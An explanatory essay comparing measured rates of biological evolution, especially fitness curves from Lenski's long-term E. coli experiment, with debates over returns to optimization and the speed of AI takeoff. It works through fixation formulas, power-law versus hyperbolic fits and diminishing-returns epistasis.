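# What measured rates of biological evolution say about returns to optimization in AI takeoff

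## Fitness, optimization and AI takeoff: the ideas needed to compare them

In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more offspring become common in a population. This is a kind of search, in which random mutation changes organisms and differences in reproduction retain the useful changes. Biologists have measured the pace of this search in laboratory cultures, living species and fossils. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in those measurements because AI development is also a search for improvements, and forecasts of it depend heavily on whether each improvement makes the next one harder or easier to find.

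Writers on AI takeoff have drawn opposite lessons from evolution. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the evolution of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) shows no sign that steady selection produced smaller and smaller gains in cognitive ability, and expects a self-improving AI's abilities to rise steeply. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites evolution for the opposite view, arguing that the mechanisms of evolution themselves evolve, yet no biological runaway followed because every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar split in the wider debate about self-improving AI, with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on one side, and on the other critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who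 expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent an explosion.

### Takeoff and feedback

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how fast it will be and how to define its speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two common definitions. Bostrom measures the calendar time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A four-year doubling still means growth of about 19% a year. If a laboratory's systems quickly became superintelligent before anyone deployed them, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's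 definition even though economic output had barely changed. If biological measurements are relevant to takeoff at all, they are relevant to ability, so Bostrom's definition is the one that matters here.

Feedback means that the thing being improved also does the improving, as when AI does AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. A partial version of this loop already operates. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the past year's gains in the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores would have taken two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. It attached substantial uncertainty to the figure,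 and Anthropic, which had commissioned the work, redacted the most useful evidence.

A feedback loop can still die out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, in which the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that follow from each neutron. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The first artificial pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive after a delay. If the promptly emitted neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

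The pace of a loop therefore depends on both the gain per round and how long each round takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. Ord proves that if the generation time cannot shrink below some minimum, ability cannot reach infinity in finite time as long as the gain per round is finite, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord's examples of generation times in AI range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model to decades for a new chip-making technology.

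Estimates disagree on whether today's loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts current returns below the threshold. The central estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) satisfy the conditions for a software-driven explosion, but their error ranges are wide.

### Progress against effort and progress against time

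A return curve shows how much improvement a search yields as total effort grows. Effort can be researcher-hours, computing power or, in evolution, generations of selection. The invented numbers below show total improvement, in points, for each of the three basic shapes of curve.

| Total effort (units) | Diminishing | Linear | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
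| 3 | 18 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 70 |

The fourth unit of effort adds 2 points on the diminishing curve, 10 on the linear one and 25 on the accelerating one. A diminishing curve can rise without a ceiling. If every doubling of total effort adds 10 points, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Economists who model AI research often summarize the curve with one number, the returns parameter *r*, which is the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

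Historical records usually show progress over time rather than a return curve. The two have the same shape only if effort arrives at a constant rate. The next table applies three effort schedules to the curve just mentioned, which gives 10 points of ability after one unit of effort and 10 more each time total effort doubles. In the last column, yearly effort is one unit for every 10 points of ability already reached, a simple form of feedback.

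| Year | One unit of effort a year | Total effort doubles every year | Effort grows with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| 4 | 33 | 50 | 44 |
| 5 | 36 | 60 | 49 |

Progress is perfectly steady under the middle schedule, so someone who saw only that column might infer linear returns, even though returns diminish exactly as much as in the other columns. With feedback, yearly effort more than quadruples by the fifth year, but the yearly gain still falls from 10 points to 5, so feedback helps here without producing an explosion.

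With a linear return curve, where each unit of effort always adds 10 points, the same feedback doubles ability every year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. With an accelerating curve, growth can outpace any exponential. Yudkowsky gives a minimal example of the pessimistic case, in which an AI invests work *w* in itself, gains log(*w*), adds that gain to its work and tries again. For *w* = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first gain is 6.91, and reinvesting it raises the next gain by less than 0.01.

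It is hard to determine how the strength of selection varied over evolutionary history. Yudkowsky uses elapsed time as a proxy for cumulative selection on hominin brains, but grants that this selection probably intensified. If it did, the gain per unit of selection rose less steeply than the gain per million years.

### Natural selection as a search

A mutation is a random change in an organism's genetic material. Its selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional fitness advantage it gives its carrier. If the population's average fitness is set at 1, a carrier has fitness 1 + *s*, so *s* = 0.03 means 3% more surviving offspring than average. Fixation is the spread of a mutation until every member of the population carries it. Most beneficial mutations never reach fixation. When evolution is viewed as a search, each one that does is a completed step.

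The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new beneficial mutation has a chance of fixation of about 2*s* in a large population of constant size, a result that *Rates of Evolution* calls classic. The chance is low because the mutation starts in a single individual, which may leave no offspring whatever its merits. Let *p* be the probability that the mutation's line survives. If carriers leave a random number of offspring (following a Poisson distribution) that averages 1 + *s*, the line dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives

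1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*).

For small *s* and *p*, expanding the exponential leaves *sp* ≈ *p*²/2, and so *p* ≈ 2*s*.

Once a mutation has survived this early bad luck, its spread is nearly deterministic. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 1 + *s*. In a population of *N*, that ratio has to grow from about 1/*N*, when there is one carrier, to about *N*, when there is one non-carrier. This is an increase by a factor of *N*², which takes about ln(*N*²)/*s* = 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

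Yudkowsky calculates how long a mutation with a 3% advantage would take to reach fixation, meaning that it has spread through the whole population, in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is about 13.12, and twice that divided by 0.03 is 875 generations. That is about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation, or about five weeks for a microbe that divides every hour. Each such mutation has a 6% chance of fixation, so it would have to arise about 17 times, on average, to succeed once.

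Population size has little effect on the time. A population of 100,000 needs 768 generations instead of 875. An account at Discover uses ln(2*N*) in the formula because each individual in a species like ours carries two copies of a gene, which raises the answer only from 875 to 921.

The size of the advantage matters much more. If *s* is halved to 0.015, the mutation has a 3% chance of fixation and takes 1,750 generations to spread if it succeeds. It also brings half the benefit. The expected gain from each such mutation, which is its benefit multiplied by its chance of fixation, therefore falls by three quarters, from 0.0018 to 0.00045. If the supply of beneficial mutations stays the same while their advantages shrink, adaptation slows by a larger factor than the advantages shrink.

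These formulas are approximations for a population of constant size in which one mutation spreads without interference from others. Natural populations change in size, and many mutations may spread at once. Sexual reproduction lets selection act on independent mutations in parallel, but Yudkowsky points out that a mutation that helps only in the presence of another gains little until the other is common. Three such steps in sequence, each with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, could take up to 2,600 generations even with no wait for each mutation to appear. A human engineer can change several interdependent parts together, which is one reason to doubt that evolution's timescales carry over to engineering.

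### What the studies measure

Biologists have no general measure of evolutionary progress, and each kind of study uses its own. In experiments with microbes, researchers measure competitive fitness by mixing an evolved population with its ancestor and comparing how fast the two multiply. Those who study fossils and living animals usually measure body traits, such as bone length or tooth size. For hominins, the most common measure is brain volume, which researchers estimate from the space inside a skull.

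None of these measures is intelligence. Competitive fitness depends on the environment, and a bacterium that multiplies faster on one sugar may do no better on another. A longer tooth may or may not help its owner, and it has no obvious bearing on thought. Brain volume comes closest, but it is only loosely related to intelligence. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ among living people, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Volume and cell counts can also mislead in comparisons across species, since an African elephant has nearly three times as many neurons as a human.

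Agreeing on a measure would not settle the shape of the curve either, because the shape also depends on the scale used. Ord's example is computer chess, where programs' Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points three times would therefore see its odds against that opponent rise to 10, 100 and then 1,000 to one. The same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds, and nothing about chess makes either the true description. Brain volume has the same ambiguity. If a lineage's brain grew by 10% every hundred thousand years, a plot of its volume would curve upward in cubic centimetres but be a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

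### Why selection ordinarily lacks feedback

Selection produced the cat's brain, which the cat uses to learn throughout its life. But its genes do not record what it learns, and it cannot choose which mutations its kittens receive. Mutation, inheritance and unequal reproduction act on its descendants much as they did on its ancestors. Improvements accumulate in cats over generations, but they do not make cats better at designing their descendants, and the evolutionary process stays almost the same.

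The separation is not complete. Sexual recombination evolved, and it changed how selection combines mutations. Mutation rates and mate choice also evolve. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* adds population size, since a fitter species tends to be more numerous and so has more chances to produce beneficial mutations. This feedback is real but weak. Ten times as many animals produce about ten times as many mutations per generation, but each mutation is no more useful than before, and food and territory eventually stop the population from growing. The absence of runaway improvement in biology is therefore poor evidence about a loop in which the product takes over the search for improvements.

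The same gap limits the argument from hominins, whose brains grew through selection rather than by redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky observes that all recorded technological progress came from an essentially constant human brain architecture. An AI system that improves the training of its successor changes the optimizer as well as the product. Evolutionary data can at most suggest a return curve for such a system, and a forecaster has to estimate the strength and speed of the feedback from AI research itself.

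## Bacterial fitness measured over 60,000 generations

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from one ancestral strain, each in its own flask. They provide one of the longest records of an evolutionary search under nearly constant conditions. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) recounts that Lenski, who had been a field ecologist, turned to microbes to watch evolution as it happened. His main question was how far evolution repeats itself.

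### Daily transfers and frozen samples

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) describe the routine in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment*. Each day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of every culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, which dilutes it a hundredfold. The medium contains a small, fixed amount of glucose, and the bacteria multiply until they use it up. Growing back a hundredfold takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, so the populations go through about 6.6 generations a day, or about 500 in 75 days.

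Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population at −80°C. Unlike fossils, the frozen bacteria stay alive, so a population from the early 1990s can compete in the same flask with its descendants from twenty years later.

Optimization effort is nearly constant over time in this experiment, so a plot of fitness against time is close to a plot of returns to effort. Each day the bacteria go through the same number of doublings, on the same food and in the same volume. The match is inexact partly because mutation rates rose about a hundredfold in some populations. Fink and Manhart (2026) also point out in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that the evolved populations reach lower cell densities than the ancestor did, which leaves fewer cells in which a useful mutation can arise.

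The experiment moved with Lenski from California to Michigan State University in 1991. In 2022 it moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where Lenski's former postdoctoral researcher Jeffrey Barrick took it over, and in 2025 it returned to Michigan with him. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the transfers resumed on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations and that the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace, uninterrupted transfers would have brought the count to about 85,000 by December 2026. The populations are not all at the same generation, because the laboratory restarts a contaminated population from an earlier frozen sample. When the count reached 80,000 in August 2024, one population was 2,500 generations behind.

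Fitness measurements lag behind the generation count because each one requires separate competitions. At 80,000 generations, Barrick still listed which population competes best for glucose as a question that needed more research. The measurements discussed here run to 60,000 generations.

### From colony counts to relative fitness

To measure fitness, researchers thaw an evolved sample and a reference strain, let both readjust to the medium, mix them in equal volumes and let the mixture grow. The two competitors carry different versions of a genetic marker. It has no effect on growth in these flasks, but it makes colonies come up red or white on an indicator plate. Colony counts before and after the competition therefore show how much each competitor has multiplied. Relative fitness, *w*, is the ratio of their growth rates:

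*w* = ln(final ÷ initial number of evolved cells) / ln(final ÷ initial number of ancestral cells).

Suppose a mixture starts with equal numbers of evolved and ancestral cells and grows a hundredfold in a day. If *w* = 1.5, the ancestral cells multiply about 30.6-fold and the evolved cells about 169-fold. The natural logarithms of those numbers are 3.42 and 5.13, and 5.13 / 3.42 = 1.5. By the end of the day, evolved cells outnumber ancestral ones by about 5.5 to 1.

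Everything that helps a cell multiply during the daily cycle contributes to *w*. For example, the ancestor takes about an hour to start growing after each transfer, while its evolved descendants start almost at once. A *w* of 1.5 therefore does not mean the evolved cells divide 50% faster at full speed.

Some changes do not fit this measure. The medium contains citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron but which *E. coli* cannot normally use as food in these conditions. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to eat it. This gave them food that the other cells could not use, and the population grew enough to make the flask visibly cloudier. Lenski and colleagues leave this population out of their fitness assays because the advantage of eating citrate depends strongly on how many cells are present and what share of them can do it. They also exclude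 two populations that no longer form reliably countable colonies. The late part of the fitness curve therefore describes nine populations that kept improving at the original task and omits citrate use, the most striking innovation in the experiment.

### Whether the slowdown is real

Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In supplementary data from De Visser and Lenski (2002), the mean fitness of the twelve populations was 1.48 after 5,000 generations, 1.62 after 10,000, 1.69 after 15,000 and 1.72 after 20,000. Two thirds of the gain came in the first 5,000 generations.

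All these values measure fitness relative to the ancestor, and that choice could have caused the apparent slowdown. Competitors can't always be ranked from worst to best. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, each option beats one rival and loses to the other. A milder version of this problem may have occurred in the flasks. If later bacteria kept getting much better at beating their recent predecessors, but in ways that made little difference against the distant ancestor, *w* would have flattened while adaptation continued at full speed. Biologists call fitness transitive if this does not happen, so that the fitness of C relative to A equals its fitness relative to B multiplied by B's fitness relative to A.

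The two possibilities imply very different results for a contest between bacteria from generations 20,000 and 15,000. If fitness is transitive, the later bacteria should have a relative fitness of about 1.72 / 1.69, or 1.02. If adaptation never slowed, the last 5,000 generations should have raised fitness as much as the first 5,000 did, giving a relative fitness of 1.48. Four such gains would multiply to about 4.8 times the ancestor's fitness, compared with the 1.72 times measured in assays against the ancestor.

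In *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI. Rejection of non-transitive interactions*, De Visser and Lenski (2002) took 21 samples from one population, spaced 1,000 generations apart. They competed each sample three times against each of five strains, from generations 0, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000, for a total of 315 competitions. Fitness gains slowed over time against all five competitors. On a logarithmic scale the five fitness curves were almost parallel, as they should be if fitness is transitive. The separate effects of sample and competitor explained more than 93% of the variation in log fitness, while particular pairings explained less than 2%, no more than chance would produce. The gains measured step by step also added up to the gain measured directly against the ancestor, and the total was far less than a constant rate of improvement would have produced.

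The result comes from a single population, and fitness is not always transitive in other organisms. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports one exception, though it describes reports of nontransitivity along a line of descent as rare. In Lenski's bacteria, the slowdown in *w* is a real slowdown in adaptation. De Visser and Lenski concluded that the population had acquired most of its largest improvements early and then relied on mutations that were rarer, smaller or both.

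### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

In 2002 the slowdown looked like the approach to a limit. A hyperbola, which flattens toward a fixed ceiling, fitted the first 20,000 generations very well, and biologists commonly expect a population in an unchanging environment to run out of improvements eventually. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) reopened the question in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, using measurements through 50,000 generations. They fitted two curves, with *t* standing for generations:

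Hyperbolic model: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

Power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

In both models, fitness starts at 1, the ancestor's fitness relative to itself, and rises more and more slowly. In the hyperbolic model, the fraction *t* / (*t* + 4431) approaches 1 as *t* grows, so *w* can never exceed 1.7007, and half of the total improvement occurs by generation 4,431. The power law has no maximum. Once *t* is large, each doubling of *t* multiplies *w* by about 2^0.0950, or 1.07.

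The power law reaches fitness *w* at generation *t* = (*w*^(1/0.0950) − 1) / 0.00515.

| Relative fitness, *w* | Generations needed | Time at 6.6 generations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 335 | 7 weeks |
| 1.2 | 1,130 | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 6,500 | 2.7 years |
| 1.6 | 27,000 | 11 years |
| 2.0 (extrapolated) | 286,000 | 118 years |

Fitness takes about 5,400 generations to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and nearly four times as many to rise from 1.4 to 1.6. The last row is far beyond any measurement and assumes that the same formula continues to hold.

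The two curves are hard to tell apart over most of the measured range, differing by at most about 0.03 between 5,000 and 40,000 generations. The hyperbola is slightly higher at 10,000 generations (1.49 against 1.46) and slightly lower at 40,000 (1.63 against 1.66). Extrapolated to a million generations, they differ much more, with the hyperbola at 1.70 and the power law at 2.25.

Wiser and colleagues favoured the power law partly because it fitted better. Its correlation with the data was 0.986, compared with 0.969 for the hyperbola, and the two formulas are equally flexible because each has two adjustable numbers. Fink and Manhart object that Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to the individual populations but scored them against the average of the populations, which smooths away much of the scatter. When the curves are scored against the same data used for the fit, the correlations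 fall to 0.837 for the power law and 0.826 for the hyperbola. The power law still fits better, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence on its own.

Forecasting gave a stronger reason to prefer the power law. Wiser and colleagues refitted both curves to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, and extended them over the rest. The hyperbola consistently underpredicted later fitness, while the power law tracked it closely. A hyperbola's ceiling is estimated from how much the data have already flattened, so when improvement is slow but persistent, a fit to early data tends to place the ceiling too low. A forecast based on the hyperbola's excellent fit in 2002 would have been too low for this reason.

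They also derived a power law from a model of how beneficial mutations compete and how their benefits shrink in fitter bacteria, so the formula has some theoretical support beyond its fit. The formula has no ceiling, but it doesn't give absurd results at any relevant timescale. Lenski and colleagues note that even millions of generations ahead, it implies growth rates that some species of bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions.

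The absolute values of *w* are less certain than the shape of the curve. Mean fitness after 20,000 generations was 1.72 in the older measurements but between 1.55 and 1.58 on both 2013 curves, so comparisons are most reliable within a single series of assays.

### The forecast tested at 60,000 generations

Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the power law implied a fitness gain of only 3.9%, and the hyperbola 1.3%. Differences this small would have been difficult to measure against the ancestor, which loses so badly that few of its cells remain to be counted. Lenski and colleagues therefore used a fitter competitor, a strain from one of the populations at 40,000 generations. The competitions were then close enough to run for three days instead of one, which gave small differences time to build up. Over three days, a 5% fitness advantage turns equal numbers into a ratio of about two to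 one.

The team tested nine populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations, with 42 competitions planned for each of the 27 samples. After they discarded eight failed assays and 13 extreme values, 1,113 measurements remained. Average fitness rose in every population in both 10,000-generation intervals. If fitness had stopped changing, the chance of measurement noise producing this pattern would have been less than one in ten million.

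| Generations | Measured gain | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The hyperbola failed clearly in all three rows. The power law did much better but was not exactly right. If it were the true average, a gap as large as that between 3.9% and 5.1% would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The second row is the cleanest test because the 2013 curves were fitted to measurements up to 50,000 generations, so only the last 10,000 were new. Over those 10,000 generations, the measured gain was five times what the hyperbola implied and about one and a half times what the power law implied.

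Fitness also rose slightly more in the second half of the period than in the first. Under the power law, the gain should have shrunk by 0.39 percentage points, but it grew by 0.29. With nine populations and such small changes, this is well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.42), so it is no evidence that the bacteria had begun to improve faster. It does count against any curve that flattens more sharply than the power law. Lenski and colleagues comment that if their data were better fit by a different formula, it would be one that slows down less.

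Using a new opponent again depended on fitness being transitive. To check this, the team used the power law fitted to each population in 2013 to predict its fitness at 60,000 generations relative to the new opponent. Predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.82. Four populations did better than predicted and five did worse, whereas a systematic distortion would have pushed most of them in the same direction.

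The populations varied considerably around this average, with gains over the 20,000 generations ranging from 2.5% to 7.6%. The three with raised mutation rates were the fittest of the nine at every stage. The population that gained least was also the least fit to begin with, which counts against the idea that populations with more room for improvement improve faster. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it had accumulated disruptive mutations that left it with fewer ways to improve, though they call this conjecture. A single return curve for the whole experiment summarizes twelve populations that began identically and have since diverged.

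The measurements undermine the ceiling of 1.70 in the hyperbola fitted to the data through 50,000 generations. That curve allowed a further gain of at most 4.3% after generation 40,000, but the bacteria had gained 5.1% by generation 60,000. A higher ceiling is still possible. A curve that levels off at *w* = 3 after many millions of generations could match the power law across all the data collected so far. Lenski and colleagues allow for this when they write that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

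### How the choice of measure changes the curve

The exponent of 0.095 depends on how researchers express fitness. Since the ancestor has *w* = 1 by definition, the improvement over the ancestor is *s* = *w* − 1. Fink and Manhart fitted a power law that starts from zero, *s* = (α*t*)^β, to this improvement, using the measurements through 50,000 generations. The best fit had α = 0.000007 and β = 0.30. With this fit, doubling the elapsed time increases the improvement by 23%, whereas in the original formula it increases fitness by 7%. The power law again fit slightly better than the hyperbola, explaining 70.1% of the variation compared with 68.2%.

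The refitted curve uses a slightly different formula and a different scale, but it stays close to the original over the measured range. With the refitted values, fitness should rise by about 5.2% between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, closer to the measured 5.1% than the original power law's prediction. Both curves are unbounded and fitted to the same data, but they differ by a factor of two in when fitness doubles. The original reaches *w* = 2 at 286,000 generations and the refitted curve at roughly 140,000.

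Fink and Manhart also object to *w* because its denominator depends on the opponent. In the mixture described earlier, the evolved cells' log growth was 5.13 and the ancestor's was 3.42, a difference of 1.71. Suppose the evolved cells became more wasteful, so that the glucose ran out sooner and the ancestor's log growth fell to 3.00, but the difference stayed at 1.71. Then *w* would rise from 1.50 to 1.57, even though the evolved cells were outgrowing the ancestor by no more per day than before. Fink and Manhart recommend using the difference instead, which they call fitness per cycle.

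This could have undermined the main result. In a simulation where bacteria improve their growth for a while and then only become more wasteful, fitness per cycle levels off early while *w* keeps rising. Lenski's populations have become less efficient at turning glucose into cells, so the continued rise in *w* might have come from its shrinking denominator. Fink and Manhart checked this by recalculating fitness for 922 of the original competitions. The ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point, but the power law still fitted better than the hyperbola on both measures, so the absence of a visible ceiling does not depend on which measure is used.

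A different choice can reverse the direction in which the curve bends. Someone watching the flasks might care less about growth rates than about which bacteria end up filling them. Take an idealised contest in which the ancestor multiplies a hundredfold every day. Over *n* days it multiplies by 100^*n*, and a competitor with relative fitness *w* multiplies by 100^(*nw*). If the two start in equal numbers, the ratio of evolved to ancestral cells at the end is

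exp(*n* ln(100)(*w* − 1)).

The table applies this to the original power law.

| Generations of evolution | Relative fitness, *w* | Ratio after one day | Ratio after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 8 | 550 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 13 | 2,100 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 21 | 9,100 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 28 | 22,000 |

The three-day ratio grows faster over time. Per 10,000 generations, it gains about 1,600 between generations 10,000 and 20,000, about 3,500 from then until 40,000, and about 6,600 after that. Over the same period, *w* rises more and more slowly. The one-day ratio also slows, though less than *w*, with its gain per 10,000 generations falling from 4.7 in the first interval to 3.6 in the last.

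A short calculation shows where the switch occurs. Write the power law as *w* = (*at* + 1)^*b* and let *k* = *n* ln(100). The second derivative of the ratio with respect to time is positive, which means that the ratio is accelerating, when

*kw* > (1 − *b*) / *b*.

The right-hand side is about 9.5 when *b* = 0.0950. For a one-day contest, *k* is 4.6, so the condition holds only if *w* exceeds 2.07, which the power law reaches only after about 400,000 generations. For a two-day contest, *k* is 9.2 and the condition holds once *w* passes 1.03, within the first hundred generations. For a three-day contest, it holds from the start. Whether the bacteria show diminishing or accelerating returns on this measure therefore depends on the length of the contest, which has nothing to do with how they evolved.

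In a real flask, the competitors share a fixed supply of glucose, so as the evolved cells take over, the ancestor doubles fewer times and the ratio grows less than the formula implies. The numbers would be realistic only if the evolved cells started out so rare that they used little of the glucose throughout. The ratio in the table would then be the factor by which the number of evolved cells per ancestral cell grows.

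The same ambiguity affects the returns parameter *r*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort is measured in generations of selection, it doubled between generations 20,000 and 40,000. Over that interval, the original power law gives an *r* of 0.09 with *w* as the output, 0.25 with *w* − 1, 0.70 with the one-day ratio and 2.1 with the three-day ratio. Returns are diminishing when *r* is below 1 and accelerating when it is above 1, so which of the two the bacteria show depends on how output is measured.

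*w* is preferable for biology because it does not depend on how long an idealised contest runs and makes experiments of different lengths easier to compare. But this convenience does not mean that an increase from 1.6 to 1.7 matters as much as one from 1.1 to 1.2. As with chess ratings, the right scale depends on the effects of the improvement.

A limit on one of these measures implies a limit on the others. If *w* could never exceed 1.70, for example, the one-day ratio could never exceed about 25 and the three-day ratio about 16,000. The evidence against a nearby limit on *w* therefore also applies to both ratios. Whether returns diminish, however, can depend on the measure, so it has to be checked separately for each one.

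## Why fitness gains shrink: single mutations, other experiments and models

Fitness gains in a constant environment can shrink because later beneficial mutations help less, arise less often, or both. The cause matters for forecasts beyond the data, because a population using up a fixed stock of improvements must eventually stop improving, while one that keeps finding new but smaller improvements may continue for a very long time.

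### How shrinking benefits produce a power law

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations the organism has. In diminishing-returns epistasis, a beneficial mutation helps less when the organism is already fitter. Suppose two mutations each raise the ancestor's fitness by 10%. If they acted independently, an organism with both would have 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the ancestor's fitness. If it has only 1.16 times the ancestor's fitness, the second mutation added about 5.5% instead of 10%.

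Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski built this tendency into the model behind their power law. They assumed that the benefits of mutations available to the ancestor follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so small benefits are common and large ones rare. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* restates their rule that once a mutation with advantage *s* has spread, the mean benefit of the next one falls to 1/[α(1 + *gs*)], where *g* sets how strongly returns diminish. If *g* = 6 and the first mutation has a 10% advantage, the mean benefit falls to 1/1.6, or about 63%, of its starting value. A second mutation with a 6% advantage lowers it to 46% of the starting value.

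A simplified derivation shows where the power law comes from. For small *s*, 1 + *gs* is close to (1 + *s*)^*g*. Each fixation multiplies fitness by 1 + *s*, so by the time fitness has reached *w*, the typical benefit has fallen in proportion to *w*^(−*g*). Because the chance of fixation shrinks along with the benefit, the pace of adaptation falls with the square of the typical benefit. If beneficial mutations keep arising at the same rate, then

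(1/*w*) d*w*/d*t* = *C* *w*^(−2*g*),

where *C* is the initial rate of improvement. Starting from *w* = 1, the solution is

*w* = (1 + 2*gCt*)^(1/(2*g*)).

Wiser and colleagues fitted this curve, with an exponent of 1/(2*g*). *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018) gives *g* as 5.2 for the fit to all twelve populations. At that value, when fitness reaches 1.5, the typical new benefit is 12% of its initial size, and fitness grows at about 1.5% of its initial pace.

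Part of this slowdown occurs because fitter bacteria use up the day's glucose sooner, which leaves a given increase in growth rate less time to act. Baake and colleagues show that this effect would slow fitness gains even if every mutation added the same absolute amount to the growth rate. Fitness would then rise with the square root of time, which corresponds to *g* = 1. The bacteria's gains slowed far more than that, so the shorter growth period cannot be the only cause.

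### Competition between beneficial mutations

A further obstacle is that the bacteria in these flasks reproduce asexually and do not exchange genes. Suppose a useful mutation begins to spread, but before it takes over, a different useful mutation appears in another lineage. In a sexual population, some offspring could inherit both, but here the two lineages compete, and one usually dies out along with its mutation. Biologists call this clonal interference.

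In Lenski's experiment, several beneficial mutations often spread at the same time. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, put the effective population size at about 30 million. In a population that large, a mutation with a 10% advantage needs about 340 generations to spread, and one with a 1% advantage needs about 3,400. Yet the bacteria accumulated roughly 30 mutations in their first 10,000 generations, or one every 330, so many of them must have overlapped.

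Interference also means that a larger population adapts only slightly faster. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, use a standard approximation for the speed of adaptation when many mutations compete:

speed ≈ *s*² [2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)] / [ln(*s*/*U*)]²,

where *N* is population size and *U* is the chance per generation that a cell gains a beneficial mutation. Take *s* = 1% and *U* = 1 in 100,000. Raising the population from 10 million to 100 million then speeds up adaptation by only 29%. If mutations arose so rarely that they never competed, the same increase would make adaptation ten times as fast. Parallel search therefore has diminishing returns of its own in an asexual population.

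But clonal interference alone cannot explain why fitness gains slow over time. If the supply and size of beneficial mutations stayed constant, interference would make adaptation slower, but its rate would remain steady. In the model of Wiser and colleagues, interference affects how quickly fitness moves along the curve, while *g* determines the curve's shape.

### Tests with engineered combinations

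Researchers can test for diminishing returns by putting the same mutation into strains of different fitness. Khan, Dinh and colleagues (2011), in *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population*, did this with the first five mutations to fix in one of Lenski's populations. The larger the expected benefit of a combination of these mutations, the further its measured fitness fell short. Four of the five mutations helped less in fitter strains, while the fifth helped more.

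Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011), in *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in another bacterium and worked out a reason for it. They used *Methylobacterium extorquens*, which can live on methanol, and replaced one of its metabolic pathways with a pathway from a different species. The engineered strain grew on methanol at a third of the normal rate. Eight populations of it then evolved for 600 generations, and their fitness rose by 66.8% on average.

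The team sequenced one evolved strain, whose fitness had risen to 1.94, and found nine mutations. They treated six of these as a single unit, because most were hard to reconstruct or seemed unimportant. That left four changes, and the team built all 16 combinations of them. Each change on its own raised the ancestor's fitness by 10% to 51%. All four were beneficial in every combination, but three helped less in fitter strains.

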